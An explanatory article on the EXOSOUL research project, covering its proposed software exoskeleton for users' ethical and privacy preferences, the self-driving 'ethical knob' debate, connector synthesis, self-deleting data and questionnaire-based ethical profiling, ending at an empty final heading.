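# The 2019 proposal for a software exoskeleton to protect citizens' ethics and privacy

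## The paper's argument that autonomous systems take moral choices from their users

EXOSOUL is a research framework for software that mediates a person's interactions with digital systems according to that person's moral and privacy preferences. Marco Autili, Davide Di Ruscio, Paola Inverardi, Patrizio Pelliccione and Massimo Tivoli introduced it in 2019 in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*, published in volume 7 of IEEE Access. Their work belongs to the Software Engineering and Architecture Group at the University of L'Aquila in Italy, and the university funds a project also called EXOSOUL. In a talk in Pisa, Inverardi (2021) listed all five on the project's team, alongside philosophers, sociologists and psychologists. Much of the later explanation of the project's reasoning comes from her, and the EXOSOUL meeting list shows her presenting it again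 on 30 September 2025.

The article is a research agenda. In the abstract, Autili and colleagues announce a framework and a set of open problems, which they discuss "in terms of their feasibility and risks", but mention no finished program or experiment. The problems are how to learn a citizen's ethical preferences, how to make personal data enforce their owner's rules ("active data"), and how to generate connectors that enforce the user's preferences in dealings with a system ("ethical actuators"). The summary on the EXOSOUL site repeats most of the abstract nearly verbatim, with a citizen named Aurora in place of "users". Elsewhere the site makes claims that go beyond the abstract, and some of these are the most disputable parts of the case.

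### From decisions made for users to software of their own

Software increasingly makes decisions on people's behalf or, as Autili and colleagues put it, "over and above them", meaning without asking them. Autonomous systems in this sense can include simple phone apps as well as self-driving cars.

The complaint concerns only the decisions that a democratic society leaves to individuals, which break no law, violate no fundamental right and express a personal ethics. This definition comes from a book chapter, *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* (Inverardi, 2021). The 2019 abstract refers more loosely to citizens' "moral rights". A passenger has no claim to a say in whether a car brakes at a red light, for example, because the law has settled the matter. User autonomy is a person's ability to make the choices that are left to individuals. A machine that makes them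 instead deprives the person of those choices, even if it injures nobody and leaks no data.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied in full since May 2018, and scientific societies and companies were drafting criteria for transparent and accountable algorithms. On the EXOSOUL site, the team gives two reasons not to rely on such rules to protect users' moral choices. The first is that full adherence is very difficult, perhaps impossible, though by itself that is a reason for better enforcement. The second, stronger reason is that even when producers comply, they keep the power and the burden of protecting users, who remain passive consumers. Transparency lets a user learn how a system made a decision, but gives her no means of making a different one.

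Cookie banners illustrate the point. European law requires websites to ask for consent, but the companies design the question, and Inverardi observes that answering it is so complex and slow, even for an expert, that users often just accept or refuse everything. In *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect Ethics and Privacy of Users*, the abstract of an invited talk, she credits the GDPR with having effectively improved users' protection, but in the chapter she calls it debatable whether such rules protect human dignity. The two judgements are consistent if protecting people's data and preserving their freedom of choice are separate tasks, a distinction on which the project depends.

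The team has some institutional support in *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), a report for the EU's data protection supervisor that the project site cites. In it, the EDPS Ethics Advisory Group found data protection law valuable but inadequate to the new ethical problems. For example, the rule that whoever collects data must limit its use to a stated purpose is hard to reconcile with analysis meant to discover unforeseen patterns. But the group also declined to assume that software can capture or compute human judgement, and placed ethics in the part of conduct that resists calculation. That position conflicts with EXOSOUL's plan to compute a good deal of ethics.

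Autili and colleagues conclude from the weakness of regulation that users need a software exoskeleton, personal software that blocks or adapts interactions users would find unacceptable by their own standards. This argument has a gap, because producers still write the systems that the exoskeleton interacts with, and it cannot force a system to accept a choice for which the system has no interface. The EXOSOUL team sees the difficulty. It expects the project to yield technical requirements for producers, and writes that EXOSOUL citizens will deal only with the part of the digital world that accepts them. That would shift power to users if there were many such citizens, but a company could lose a few hundred of them without much harm.

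### Hard and soft ethics

The project separates the producer's responsibilities from the user's by using the distinction between hard and soft ethics drawn by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who also co-wrote the advisory group's report. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) defines hard ethics as the moral reasoning that makes or shapes the law, including reasoning against a law already in force. His examples are the dismantling of apartheid and Iceland's legislation on equal pay. Soft ethics covers what people ought to do beyond existing regulation, without trying to change it or get round it. He pictures the space for soft ethics as a trapezoid with an open top. Its base is what is technically feasible, which widens with time, and its two sides are legal compliance and human rights.

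Floridi addresses soft ethics to companies, governments and other organisations, hoping it will lead to good corporate citizenship, whereas Inverardi applies it to individuals. In her Pisa talk, she postulated that the degree to which a person may customise a machine's decisions corresponds to that person's soft ethics, while hard ethics belongs to the systems. The chapter adds that the producer guarantees compliance with hard ethics and supplies a default soft ethics, but that the user's own soft ethics should prevail over the default whenever the user expresses it.

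EXOSOUL borrows Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics but changes both terms. Floridi's soft ethics concerns what someone *ought* to do beyond what the law requires. EXOSOUL uses the term for what a user *prefers*, and a preference for one's own convenience is hardly a duty. For Floridi, hard ethics includes the case against an unjust law, but the project reduces it to the rules a product must obey, so the exoskeleton doesn't help a user whose conscience conflicts with the law. Floridi also limits soft ethics to places where regulation is already morally sound, which for him meant the European Union and excluded the United States, China and Russia. The same limit applies to an exoskeleton built on his distinction, unless its makers can defend the idea on other grounds.

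Hard and soft ethics are not always easy to separate. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a later research roadmap that also treats soft ethics as personal preference, describes the two as "sometimes intertwined inextricably". This is a problem for a design that makes one party responsible for hard ethics and relies on another to supply the soft ethics.

### The queue

Inverardi's chapter gives the simplest example. A system manages a queue for a service on a first-come, first-served basis, which its developer regards as fair by design. A user wants to give her place to an older woman. No law forbids this, and in an ordinary queue she would do it, but here she cannot because the developer did not think to include a function for exchanging places.

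Inverardi anticipates the objection that the example is artificial and trivial. She replies that digital systems have made many procedures more rigid than the law required, and that most people have heard a clerk explain that something would be possible "but the system does not allow it". The remedy is technically easy. Exchanging positions looks complicated because the system may already have tied each position to an identified person and passed that person's details to the service provider, but software can be designed to handle it. A user who expresses no preference loses nothing, because first-come ordering remains the default.

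The example is a good one, but the user could give up her place in two ways. Suppose she stands third and the older woman seventh. If they swap places and their errands take the same time, the people standing fourth, fifth and sixth wait exactly as long as before. If the user instead lets the woman in ahead of her, each of those three people moves back one place without having agreed to it. Only the swap is clearly the user's decision alone. In a physical queue people do both, and settle any objections by talking. A program would need a rule, and whoever writes it decides how much longer others may have to wait because of one person's generosity.

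The case also counts slightly against the exoskeleton as a remedy, because the user here needs a better queue system, which only its producer can supply. Her own software could at most request the exchange for her.

### Who should set a machine's ethics

Someone who gives up a place in a queue loses a few minutes, but other writers have mostly debated users' control of machines through a much more serious case, the self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. On its site, the EXOSOUL team calls this a limiting case and says that more ordinary ones exist.

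Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a car with a dial. In the altruistic position the car sacrifices its passenger to save others, in the egoistic position it sacrifices others to save its passenger, and in the impartial position it gives every life equal weight and normally minimises deaths. Their argument rests on the legal defence of necessity, which covers people who cause harm to escape a grave danger to themselves. A human driver can plead necessity if she stays on course and kills pedestrians because swerving would kill her. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car in advance is in no danger. If the car is to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, they argue, no legal system could justify the programmer's decision. The dial returns the decision to the passenger, who might then be able to plead necessity.

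The dial can also be continuous. Suppose a passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's life 0.4. Swerving carries a 50% risk of killing her, and driving on carries a 90% risk of killing the pedestrian. The car multiplies each risk by its weight, gets 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for driving on, and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70%, driving on scores 0.28 and the car drives on, although it would have swerved if the two lives had equal weight. If the passenger's weight is 0.95, the car would drive on and kill the pedestrian for certain rather than expose her to a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this and leave each legal system to limit how selfish the setting can be.

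Gogoll and Müller, whose argument Contissa and colleagues summarise, want one mandatory setting for everybody. They argue that letting people choose creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Whatever other cars do, a passenger is safer in one that puts her first. Everyone has the same reason to choose that setting, so the roads fill with cars that will sacrifice several strangers to save one occupant. Each person, who is sometimes a pedestrian too, then runs a greater risk than if all cars minimised total harm. Anyone who chooses an impartial setting when others don't takes on extra risk and gets no protection in return, so they conclude that only a rule binding everyone can solve the problem.

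Contissa and colleagues reply that people may refuse to use cars with an imposed impartial setting, and so lose the safety that automation offers. They cite surveys from 2015 in which most participants wanted other people to have harm-minimising cars but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* later reported that, in Britain and Japan, every mandated setting attracted fewer would-be buyers than a driverless car with no algorithm specified. If driverless cars prevent many crashes, a rule meant to save the most lives could therefore save fewer by discouraging people from buying them. These results show that people dislike particular mandates, but they are only indirect evidence that cars with a dial would sell better, and the purchases were hypothetical.

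Some writers reject both options. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* does so on both deontological and utilitarian grounds. Germany's act on autonomous driving bars a car from taking personal characteristics into account when a risk to human life is unavoidable, so a user there could not lawfully have a setting that favoured the young over the old. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the act does not define these characteristics.

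In her Pisa talk, Inverardi listed the knob and the mandatory setting as a philosophical debate and took no side on her slides. The project's own premises suggest a mandatory setting for choices about which stranger dies. If the user's space ends where other people's fundamental rights begin, such choices lie mostly outside it, and Gogoll and Müller's argument is strong there. Their argument has little force against someone who gives away her own place in a queue, since she is the one who loses by it. The case for user control is therefore better in everyday examples like the queue than in the famous one about who dies. The difficult cases lie between these, where one user's lawful preference slightly disadvantages somebody else.

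### Whether responsibility passes to the user

The EXOSOUL team also claims on its site, though not in the 2019 abstract, that returning some control to users "helps to solve liability issues in autonomous systems", because responsibility can then follow the ethics that each user has specified. Producers "can be relieved from the liability burden", on the principle that whoever makes a choice answers for it. This also gives the team something to offer producers in return for opening up their systems.

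Contissa and colleagues partly agree. They write that the knob would move responsibility for the fundamental ethical choices from manufacturers to users, which could help such cars reach the market. But a user whom necessity excuses from punishment might still owe compensation to the victims, and an egoistic setting should mean a higher insurance premium.

The same article contains the strongest objection, that if the dial permits an illegal choice, both the passenger and the manufacturer who designed it to permit that choice are liable. Letting the passenger choose is itself a design decision, for which the designer is responsible. The article takes this point from the philosopher Patrick Lin, whose 2014 magazine piece on cars with adjustable ethics is titled *Here's a Terrible Idea*. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a related position in 2017. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous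 Driving* (2026) summarises it as holding that whoever approves a technology that creates risk should bear more responsibility than someone who merely uses it.

A producer could respond by blocking every illegal setting. That fits EXOSOUL's division of labour, in which the producer guarantees hard ethics, but the claim then covers much less. The producer is still answerable for drawing the legal line correctly and for making the machine carry out the user's choice, and such faults account for much of the liability producers face. The user takes on responsibility only for lawful choices, which carry less liability to transfer, apart from compensation of the kind Contissa and colleagues describe.

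Responsibility is harder to assign with EXOSOUL than with the knob. A passenger who turns the knob to "egoistic" knows what she has chosen. EXOSOUL is meant to infer users' preferences and generate the controlling software from them, so a harmful decision might come from the user's values, a mistaken inference about them, or a fault in the generated code. Holding the user responsible would require a way to tell these causes apart afterwards.

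## The proposed software, followed through a dispute over a parking space

Autili and colleagues set three research challenges: learning users' ethical preferences, active data, and ethical actuators. The group has approached the first mainly through questionnaires. The other two are engineering problems, and the parking dispute in Inverardi's chapter, *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, involves both.

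Two connected self-driving cars, A and B, want the same space at a big shopping mall. Each carries one passenger, and the passenger in B is in poor health. Both are rental cars with many users, so they follow a default that their producers chose. Each looks for the free space nearest to where its passenger is going, and if two cars want the same space, the closer car takes it. Car A is closer. Events then run as follows:

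1. Car A, following the default, is about to take the space.
2. Car B tells A that its passenger is unwell, because that passenger has agreed to disclose it. Inverardi calls this a "tradeoff privacy disposition": the passenger gives up some privacy in the hope that drivers nearby will be generous.
3. The passenger in A has a "generosity disposition", which shows itself when somebody is in poor health.
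4. Car A leaves the space to B.

*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) uses "disposition" as a technical term for a property that may manifest if something triggers it. A glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. In the same way, A's passenger is generous all day, and the news about B is the trigger. This is convenient for a programmer because the software can store one general preference instead of an instruction for every car park.

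Inverardi compares the disclosure to the signs people put on their cars, such as "baby on board". She also calls the producers' default utilitarian, which is doubtful. Suppose the next free space adds 100 metres of walking, and each metre is four times as hard on B's passenger as on A's. If A parks first, the extra walk causes 400 units of discomfort, and if B parks first, it causes 100. A utilitarian rule that took the illness into account would give B the space without relying on anyone's generosity. So the case partly shows that the default is crude, and the producers could improve it themselves. Personal ethics matters more in situations that no rule has a category for, such as when a passenger feels faint but has no disability permit.

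### Where the ethical actuator sits

In engineering, an actuator is the part of a machine that does the physical work, such as the motor that turns a car's wheels. An ethical actuator is only software. On its site, the EXOSOUL team places it between the "autonomous engine", which makes the decisions, and the machine's physical actuators. If car A's autonomous engine ordered the car to take the space, the ethical actuator would receive the order before the steering and brakes did. It could let the order through, block it, or replace it with another, such as an order to drive on to the next free space.

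LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre for building ethical and legal reasoning into machines, includes a similar checkpoint, and Inverardi showed a diagram from it in her Pisa talk. A planner suggests actions, and a separate ethical reasoner evaluates each one before the machine carries it out. The reasoner applies ethical and legal theories that somebody has written into the system, and it provides an explanation for each verdict. An EXOSOUL actuator would instead apply one user's preferences, so the same car would behave differently for its next passenger.

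The project's descriptions differ on where the software sits. In the 2019 abstract, ethical actuators mediate between the user and the digital world. Inverardi's slides likewise show the exoskeleton outside the autonomous system, with the user's soft ethics on one side and the system's hard ethics on the other. They also mark where a car would provide "interfaces for user personalization". On the project's site, however, the actuator is inside the machine.

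If the actuator runs inside the car's control system, it can stop a decision, but the carmaker has to let software generated for a passenger into the path between the car's decisions and its brakes, where a bug or a short delay could kill someone. If it runs outside, it can only make requests, which the car can check for safety and can refuse. Requests are enough for a dispute over a parking space, where a second's delay hurts nobody. Emergency braking for a pedestrian should bypass the user's software, and the project's premises allow that because the decision isn't the passenger's to make.

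An external exoskeleton also suits a rental car better, because passengers can bring it with them. The team imagines anything from software libraries installed on the machines a person uses to an interface that she "wears", eventually on a chip in her body. A phone would be enough for the parking dispute. Inverardi's chapter does not settle how a passenger would transfer her preferences to a car hired for an hour.

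### How a program could write the connector

Programmers can't write a connector by hand for every combination of passenger and car model, so the project aims to generate them with software. Several of its members had long worked on generating connectors for another purpose, to get separately built systems to work together. *Modeling of application- and middleware-layer interaction protocols* (Bennaceur, Bertolino and colleagues, 2010), a report for the European research project CONNECT, sets out the theory. It describes each system as an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the message that moves the system from one state to another. A procedure called matching then checks whether any mediator could let the two systems work together. If one could, a procedure called mapping builds it.

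The report applies the method to instant-messaging programs and to a popcorn sale in which the customer's and merchant's devices use different communication technologies. There the method also needs an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records which differently named messages mean the same thing.

A simplified version for car A might work like this. The passenger's exoskeleton can send one message, *yield*, and then waits for *done*. The car accepts *cancel target* followed by *set new target*, and answers *confirmed*. The vocabulary defines yielding as cancelling one target and setting another. The generated mediator receives *yield*, sends the car the two commands in order, waits for *confirmed* and returns *done*. If the car's automaton has no arrow for cancelling a target, matching fails, because translation can't add a function the car lacks.

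An ethical actuator has to forbid some actions as well as translate messages. For the forbidding, the group could draw on an older line of research. Autili, Inverardi and colleagues (2015) recount in *Automated Synthesis of Application-layer Connectors from Automata-based Specifications* how the field began by synthesizing coordinators and later took up mediators as well. A coordinator restricts what components do together, typically to keep them from getting stuck. A program can build one by taking the automaton of everything the car might do and deleting the arrows that the user's preferences rule out.

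Deleting an arrow can leave a car with no action to take. Suppose car A is in a state where the space is free and the other passenger is unwell, and the only arrow out of that state is *park*. Deleting it respects the generosity of car A's passenger but leaves the car standing in the lane. The preferences therefore have to include what the car should do instead, or the generator needs an acceptable alternative to fall back on.

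The method offers guarantees that hand-written code usually lacks. In a 2019 paper with the same title, Autili, Inverardi and colleagues characterise the conditions under which a mediator exists and is correct, and establish the limits of their method. The guarantees depend on the automata supplied to the method. If the carmaker's model omits something the car does, the proof does not cover that behaviour. A technique from Bennaceur and colleagues partly helps by recovering a system's protocol from the software itself, through data-flow analysis and testing. Their case study was Amazon's e-commerce service. A tester can send a web service thousands of harmless requests, but learning how a car behaves by provoking it in traffic would be slower and riskier.

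An ethical version also needs the user's preferences in a form that a program can compare with the car's states, and a link between moral words and the messages that cars exchange, so that the software recognises "passenger unwell" as a trigger for generosity. In her slides, Inverardi lists the gap between ethical preferences and actual decisions among the open challenges, and suggests closing it with model-to-model transformations, in which a program converts a description from one set of terms into another. She observes that the actions available in a given domain are finite, while contexts are potentially infinite but "in practice made discrete". In the parking case, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the automaton should count a sprained ankle as poor health, whereas a person who sees a stranger limp decides on the spot whether to give way.

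### What happens to the health record

Car A now holds a fact about a stranger's health, and the company that rents the car out may hold it too. A conventional permission system, such as the one on a phone, determines whether an app may read a piece of data, but it has little control over what the app's maker does with the data afterwards. The EXOSOUL team blames this on treating data as passive and leaving the rules about their use to other people's software.

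Active data would be packaged with mechanisms that govern their creation, use, sharing and destruction according to the owner's preferences. The team calls their self-deletion apoptosis, after the process by which a living cell destroys itself in response to a trigger. A timer could trigger deletion, but the team also wants it to depend on what others do with the data. Inverardi's chapter doesn't apply active data to the parking dispute, but they fit it well. The message about B's passenger could carry rules that allow A to use it only to settle who gets the space, forbid A to pass it on, and make it delete itself as soon as one of the cars has parked or anyone tries to copy it to a server.

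A year after the exoskeleton paper, Scoccia, Autili and colleagues, including Alejandro Russo, an information-security researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, demonstrated active data on mobile devices in *Hey, my data are mine!* (2020). They aim to preserve the owner's title to the data and the privacy rules she has attached. They call the work a "new ideas paper", and it appeared in the track for new ideas and emerging results at ICSE, a major software engineering conference. The abstract reports the demonstration but gives no measurements, so it is evidence that the idea can be shown working on phones, but not that it would work against a company determined to keep the data.

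The 2019 abstract goes too far in listing active data among challenges "never touched before". *Sticky Policies*, by Pearson and Casassa Mont, describes machine-readable rules that travel with data from one party to the next and define its allowed uses and the obligations that come with them. By 2019 there was enough research on this idea to fill a survey, which *Hey, my data are mine!* cites. EXOSOUL is more distinctive in aiming to derive the rules from a person's ethics and to make the deletion of data depend on its use.

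A file is a string of bytes and can't run anything, so some machine has to enforce the rules, and the owner must either trust that machine or withhold something from it. Vanish, a 2009 system for self-destructing data that Scoccia and colleagues cite, withholds the key. It encrypts the data and scatters pieces of the key over a peer-to-peer network whose machines regularly discard old entries. It splits the key using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The program picks a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, and gives three machines the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of those points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point fits every possible key. Once two of the machines have discarded their numbers, the key can't be recovered and the data can't be decrypted.

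That works only if nobody copied the data while they were readable. *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* (2019), an independent paper, points out that earlier self-expiring data required people with legitimate access to trust one another not to leak or keep an unencrypted copy. It presents TEEKAP, a system meant to enforce expiry even against those people. TEEKAP uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that are supposed to be closed even to the computer's owner. Programs can work on the data inside the sealed area and release only a result.

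Car A could use the same method. A sealed program would read the message about B's passenger, compare it with the preferences of A's passenger, and release a single word, *yield* or *park*. The rental company would never see the diagnosis, but if A's passenger gives way only to people in poor health, the company might still infer from *yield* that B's passenger is in poor health. Sealed hardware also cannot stop human readers from photographing a screen or remembering what they saw.

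### When the exchange goes wrong

In Inverardi's account, everybody is honest and the technology works. In the simplest variation, one of the passengers has expressed no preference, so the default applies, as it does in the queue, and car A parks. Car A also parks if B's passenger prefers to keep the illness private. The sick person then walks further, because help in this system depends on disclosure.

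A false disclosure is more damaging, and the chapter doesn't discuss it. Healthy passengers lose nothing by claiming to be ill, and they may win a better space. Suppose that 5% of passengers are unwell and all of them say so, while one in five of the healthy passengers lies. Among 1,000 passengers, 50 will make true claims and 190 will make false ones, so a generous passenger who gives way is usually giving way to a liar. Once people learn this, they will switch their generosity off, and sick passengers will no longer benefit from disclosing their illness. "Baby on board" signs are just as easy to fake, but people have less reason to fake them because the signs seldom win anyone a parking space.

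Certified claims would help. Scoccia and colleagues cite IRMA, an identity app that lets people prove a single fact about themselves without revealing the rest. With such a credential, B could prove that its passenger is entitled to consideration without disclosing the passenger's name or diagnosis. But a doctor or an authority would have to certify the condition in advance, which would exclude anyone who fell ill that morning. Requiring certification would also bring the system closer to existing disability permits.

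Honest passengers can also cause a deadlock. If both are unwell and generous, each car gives way to the other and the space stays empty. The EXOSOUL team lists this kind of deadlock, between users who endorse different preferences, among its research questions, and some of the group later turned to automated negotiation. A crude rule would settle the parking case by applying the default when both cars yield, so that the closer one parks.

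Suppose a third car, C, is behind A but ahead of B, and its passenger has stated no preference. When A gives up the space, the default awards it to C as the closest remaining car, so A's passenger loses her place without helping B's. An actuator that only blocks A's own decision therefore can't accomplish what its user wanted. Car A would need the power to transfer its claim to B, and C's passenger might reasonably object, like people in a queue who wait longer because of someone else's kindness.

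### What the design demands of producers

If car A offers no interface for any of this, it parks. The exoskeleton can warn its user, or advise her before she hires the car, but it can't make the car yield.

The EXOSOUL team accepts this, and calls the requirements that systems must meet to work with an exoskeleton a by-product of the project "as important as developing the shield". It expects to specify both architecture and protocols. Inverardi's chapter adds that systems must be open to more complex interactions wherever a user's moral decisions are involved. In the parking case, the carmaker would have to make the car announce a decision before acting on it and accept an alternative, and supply an accurate model of the messages the car understands. Both carmakers would need a common way to exchange and protect facts about passengers. For the cars to transfer a claim to a space, the makers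 of all the other cars in the car park would have to adopt the same rule.

The team expects producers to cooperate because exoskeleton users will avoid any system that doesn't meet their requirements. It predicts that this will break the producers' monopoly and create a new market, with business opportunities like those created by open-source software. The comparison is only partly apt. Volunteers could write a free text editor without permission from the companies that sold text editors, and people could use it the same day. An exoskeleton is useless until producers give it access to their systems, so early users would give up many services in exchange for very little.

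Refusing to deal with a system also requires an alternative. A traveller can pick another rental company if one supports exoskeletons, and most people can do without a particular phone app. But the user in Inverardi's queue may have nowhere else to get the service, particularly if a public office runs it.

A user with plenty of alternatives still has to know which systems comply. Matching could automatically test whether a car's published protocol can accommodate her preferences, but not whether the car follows that protocol. The car's passenger will notice if it replies *done* and parks anyway, but probably nobody will notice if it commits to deleting a stranger's health record and keeps a copy. The project's boycott would therefore need inspectors as well as software.

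## Two attempts to learn users' ethics by questionnaire

An exoskeleton needs some description of how generous its user is before it can give up a parking space on her behalf. In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues proposed a way to build such descriptions, which they call ethical profiles, and tried the first step on students at the University of L'Aquila.

A new user fills in a questionnaire and is assigned one of a few default profiles based on her answers. A program called the proxy then examines the websites and apps she uses. If an ethical question comes up, the proxy sends it to an inference engine, which derives an answer from her profile. The proxy then fills in the form or acts on the answer. The user confirms the choices, and her feedback customises the default profile.

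Suppose she is buying a train ticket and the site offers an optional payment to offset carbon emissions. The engine infers from her profile that she would pay, so the proxy ticks the box. She can untick it, in which case her profile will differ from the default on that point.

Users can click through the confirmation step, a weakness Inverardi also identified in cookie banners. If a user approves the ticked box without reading it, the engine treats its prediction as correct. A poor default could therefore last a long time, so the quality of the first questionnaire matters.

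*Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022), another EXOSOUL study, had already found with a fitness dataset that generic questions were suitable for sorting users into privacy profiles and recommending settings. An ethical profile has to cover a much wider variety of decisions.

### Sorting students into "virtuous" and "opportunist"

Alfieri and colleagues recruited 330 people aged 18 to 35, with an average age of about 20. They removed 13 whose scores were extreme and analysed the remaining 317. The anonymous questionnaire took about 15 minutes and measured seven traits:

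- idealism, a commitment to moral principles such as not harming others
- relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the situation
- honesty/humility
- conscientiousness
- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people
- narcissism
- normativism, the belief that values come from external norms, which three political statements measured

Each student's seven scores define a point in seven-dimensional space, and cluster analysis looks for groups of points that lie close together. The researchers began with Ward's method, which starts with each student as a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. The resulting tree suggested two groups. They then used k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each student to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats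 the last two steps until the groups stop changing. K-means returns the chosen number of groups even if the points form a single cloud with no gaps.

One group had 210 students and the other 107. The larger group scored higher on idealism, honesty/humility and conscientiousness, and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The groups did not differ in normativism. The researchers named the larger group "virtuous" and the smaller one "opportunist".

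The silhouette measures how well such groups separate. For each student, it takes the average distance to members of her own group and the average distance to members of the nearest other group, subtracts the first from the second, and divides the result by the larger distance. If those distances are 7 and 10, her silhouette is 3 divided by 10, or 0.3. A value near 1 means that she clearly belongs in her group, and 0 means that she is on the border between two groups. The average for the two groups was 0.3, which the researchers call acceptable, though it means that the groups overlap and many students are near the border.

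They also tried four groups because their idealism and relativism scales came from ethics position theory, which combines those two dimensions into four moral types. The silhouette score fell to 0.20. They named the groups "legalist", "sensible", "virtuous" and "opportunist", but the groups differed least on idealism and relativism. The names also fit the theory loosely, since the "legalists" scored above average on both dimensions. The theory calls such people situationists, who care more about avoiding harm than about fixed moral standards.

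### How much the groups predict

A profile is useful to an exoskeleton only if it helps predict what the user would do. The questionnaire therefore also covered how often students violated other people's privacy (for example, by using a friend's photo without permission), infringed copyright, and took precautions such as reading a website's privacy policy. Opportunists reported more violations of both kinds and fewer precautions.

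The researchers tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which calculates a number, F, by comparing the gap between group averages with the scatter inside the groups. With two groups and 317 people, group membership accounts for F/(F + 315) of the total variation. For privacy violation, that is 26.09/341.09, or about 8%. With four groups, the formula becomes 3F/(3F + 313).

| Self-reported behaviour | F, two groups | Variation explained, two groups | Variation explained, four groups |
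|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 26.09 | 8% | 7% |
| Copyright infringement | 29.89 | 9% | 8% |
| Caution | 6.37 | 2% | 4% |

More than 90% of the variation in each behaviour is therefore between people with the same profile. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen opportunist reports more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous student about two times in three. The virtuous student scores higher on caution about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The differences are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to sampling alone, but they are too small to justify acting on an individual's behalf.

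The published tables label the figures in brackets beside each average as standard deviations, but they are evidently standard errors, which measure how precisely the study estimated each average. For privacy violation among the virtuous, the figure is 0.066. The researchers had rescaled every score to a standard deviation of 1 across the sample, and dividing a standard deviation of about 0.96 by the square root of 210 gives 0.066. If 0.066 were itself the standard deviation, the two groups would hardly overlap.

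A discriminant analysis classified 98.7% of the students correctly, but a high success rate was almost guaranteed. The technique finds the weighted sum of the seven trait scores that best separates the two groups, then checks how often that sum puts a student in the right one. K-means had formed the groups from those same seven scores, and with two centres it splits the points along a flat boundary, which is the kind of boundary a weighted sum describes.

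Cross-validation, which leaves out each student in turn when calculating the weights, gave 98.1%. But the student's group label still came from her trait scores, so cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, and neither percentage involves her behaviour.

Even the 8% and 9% may be too high, because students rated their own behaviour in the same questionnaire that measured their traits. Students who are willing to admit that they manipulate people may also be more willing to admit that they copy software, while others may hide both. Anonymity should reduce this effect, but only records of what people did could rule it out.

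Some of the behaviours also fit EXOSOUL poorly, because the exoskeleton is supposed to act only on soft ethics. Using software without a licence is usually illegal, and using a friend's photo without permission encroaches on the friend's rights. The profiles were worst at predicting caution, the behaviour that is most clearly the user's own choice.

### Thirteen situations and the reasons for each answer

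The 2022 paper called its findings "very promising". *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) gave the "poor predictive powers" of those earlier results as the main reason for a dramatic change of method. Only Costanza Alfieri worked on both papers. The new team concluded that labelling people as idealistic or Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how they would act in specific circumstances. They also objected that using such labels means judging users, when the project is meant to respect users' preferences whatever they are.

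Their new questionnaire presents 13 everyday situations, some online and some not. In one, the respondent is about to leave a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. A messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. The respondent answers yes or no to whether she would stop and help, then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four things influenced her choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, her personal experiences, and respect for the law.

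The ratings are meant to capture motives, which a yes or no answer leaves out. Two people might both help the clerk, one out of concern for the people waiting and the other because she hopes for a favour in return. They may well act differently when there is nothing to gain. Alfieri and colleagues contrast this approach with the Moral Machine, the MIT experiment in which people chose between two actions for a self-driving car and the researchers deduced their moral preferences from the choices alone.

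They designed some situations to test a particular reason. That reason is consequences for others in the post office situation, and consequences for oneself in the one about Wikipedia's requests for donations. It is personal experience in the case of a wallet containing €1,000 and no identification, and respect for the law in the case of ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate.

Of the 122 participants in the trial, 88 finished, taking 26 minutes on average. The researchers judged that the situations worked as intended, but the figures support this only weakly. In the fruit case, the 76 people who said they would not go in and steal some gave respect for the law an average weight of 4.04, only slightly more than the 4.01 they gave personal experience. In another case, the respondent learns of a lie that damages an acquaintance's good name. The 14 people who would not tell the victim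 rated the consequences for themselves at 4.36, which the researchers take as a sign that this reason drove the answer, but they rated personal experience even higher, at 4.43.

Personal experience scored highly almost everywhere. People who would tell the victim of the lie gave it 4.20 (the text of the paper has 4.30), nearly as much as those who would not. It averaged 4.23 among those who refused to raise their own exam grades through a security hole, and 4.70 among the ten who would donate to Wikipedia. A program can't predict people's answers from a rating that stays above 4 whichever answer they give. The researchers say they expected everyone's experiences to matter, but concede that the rating is "not very informative". They planned to replace it with ratings of how gratifying the choice is and how it makes the person look to others.

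The researchers had abandoned the first questionnaire because it predicted badly, yet they report no test of whether the new one predicts better. They could have hidden each person's answer to one situation and tried to infer it from the other twelve. Such a test would need a high baseline, because most respondents agreed with one another. In the five situations for which the paper gives counts, guessing the majority's answer for everyone would be right between 80% and 94% of the time. For the exam grades, 83 of the 88 respondents said no. A profile is useful only if it predicts better than that guess, which in practice means identifying the people who differ from the majority.

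In 2023 the team announced that a larger survey was under way. The group's next major paper on the questionnaire, *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (2026), by Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, builds a formal model on it but analyses no new data. Alfieri's doctoral thesis, *Ethics and Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025), which Inverardi tutored, also covers ethical preferences.

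### Preferences as dispositions

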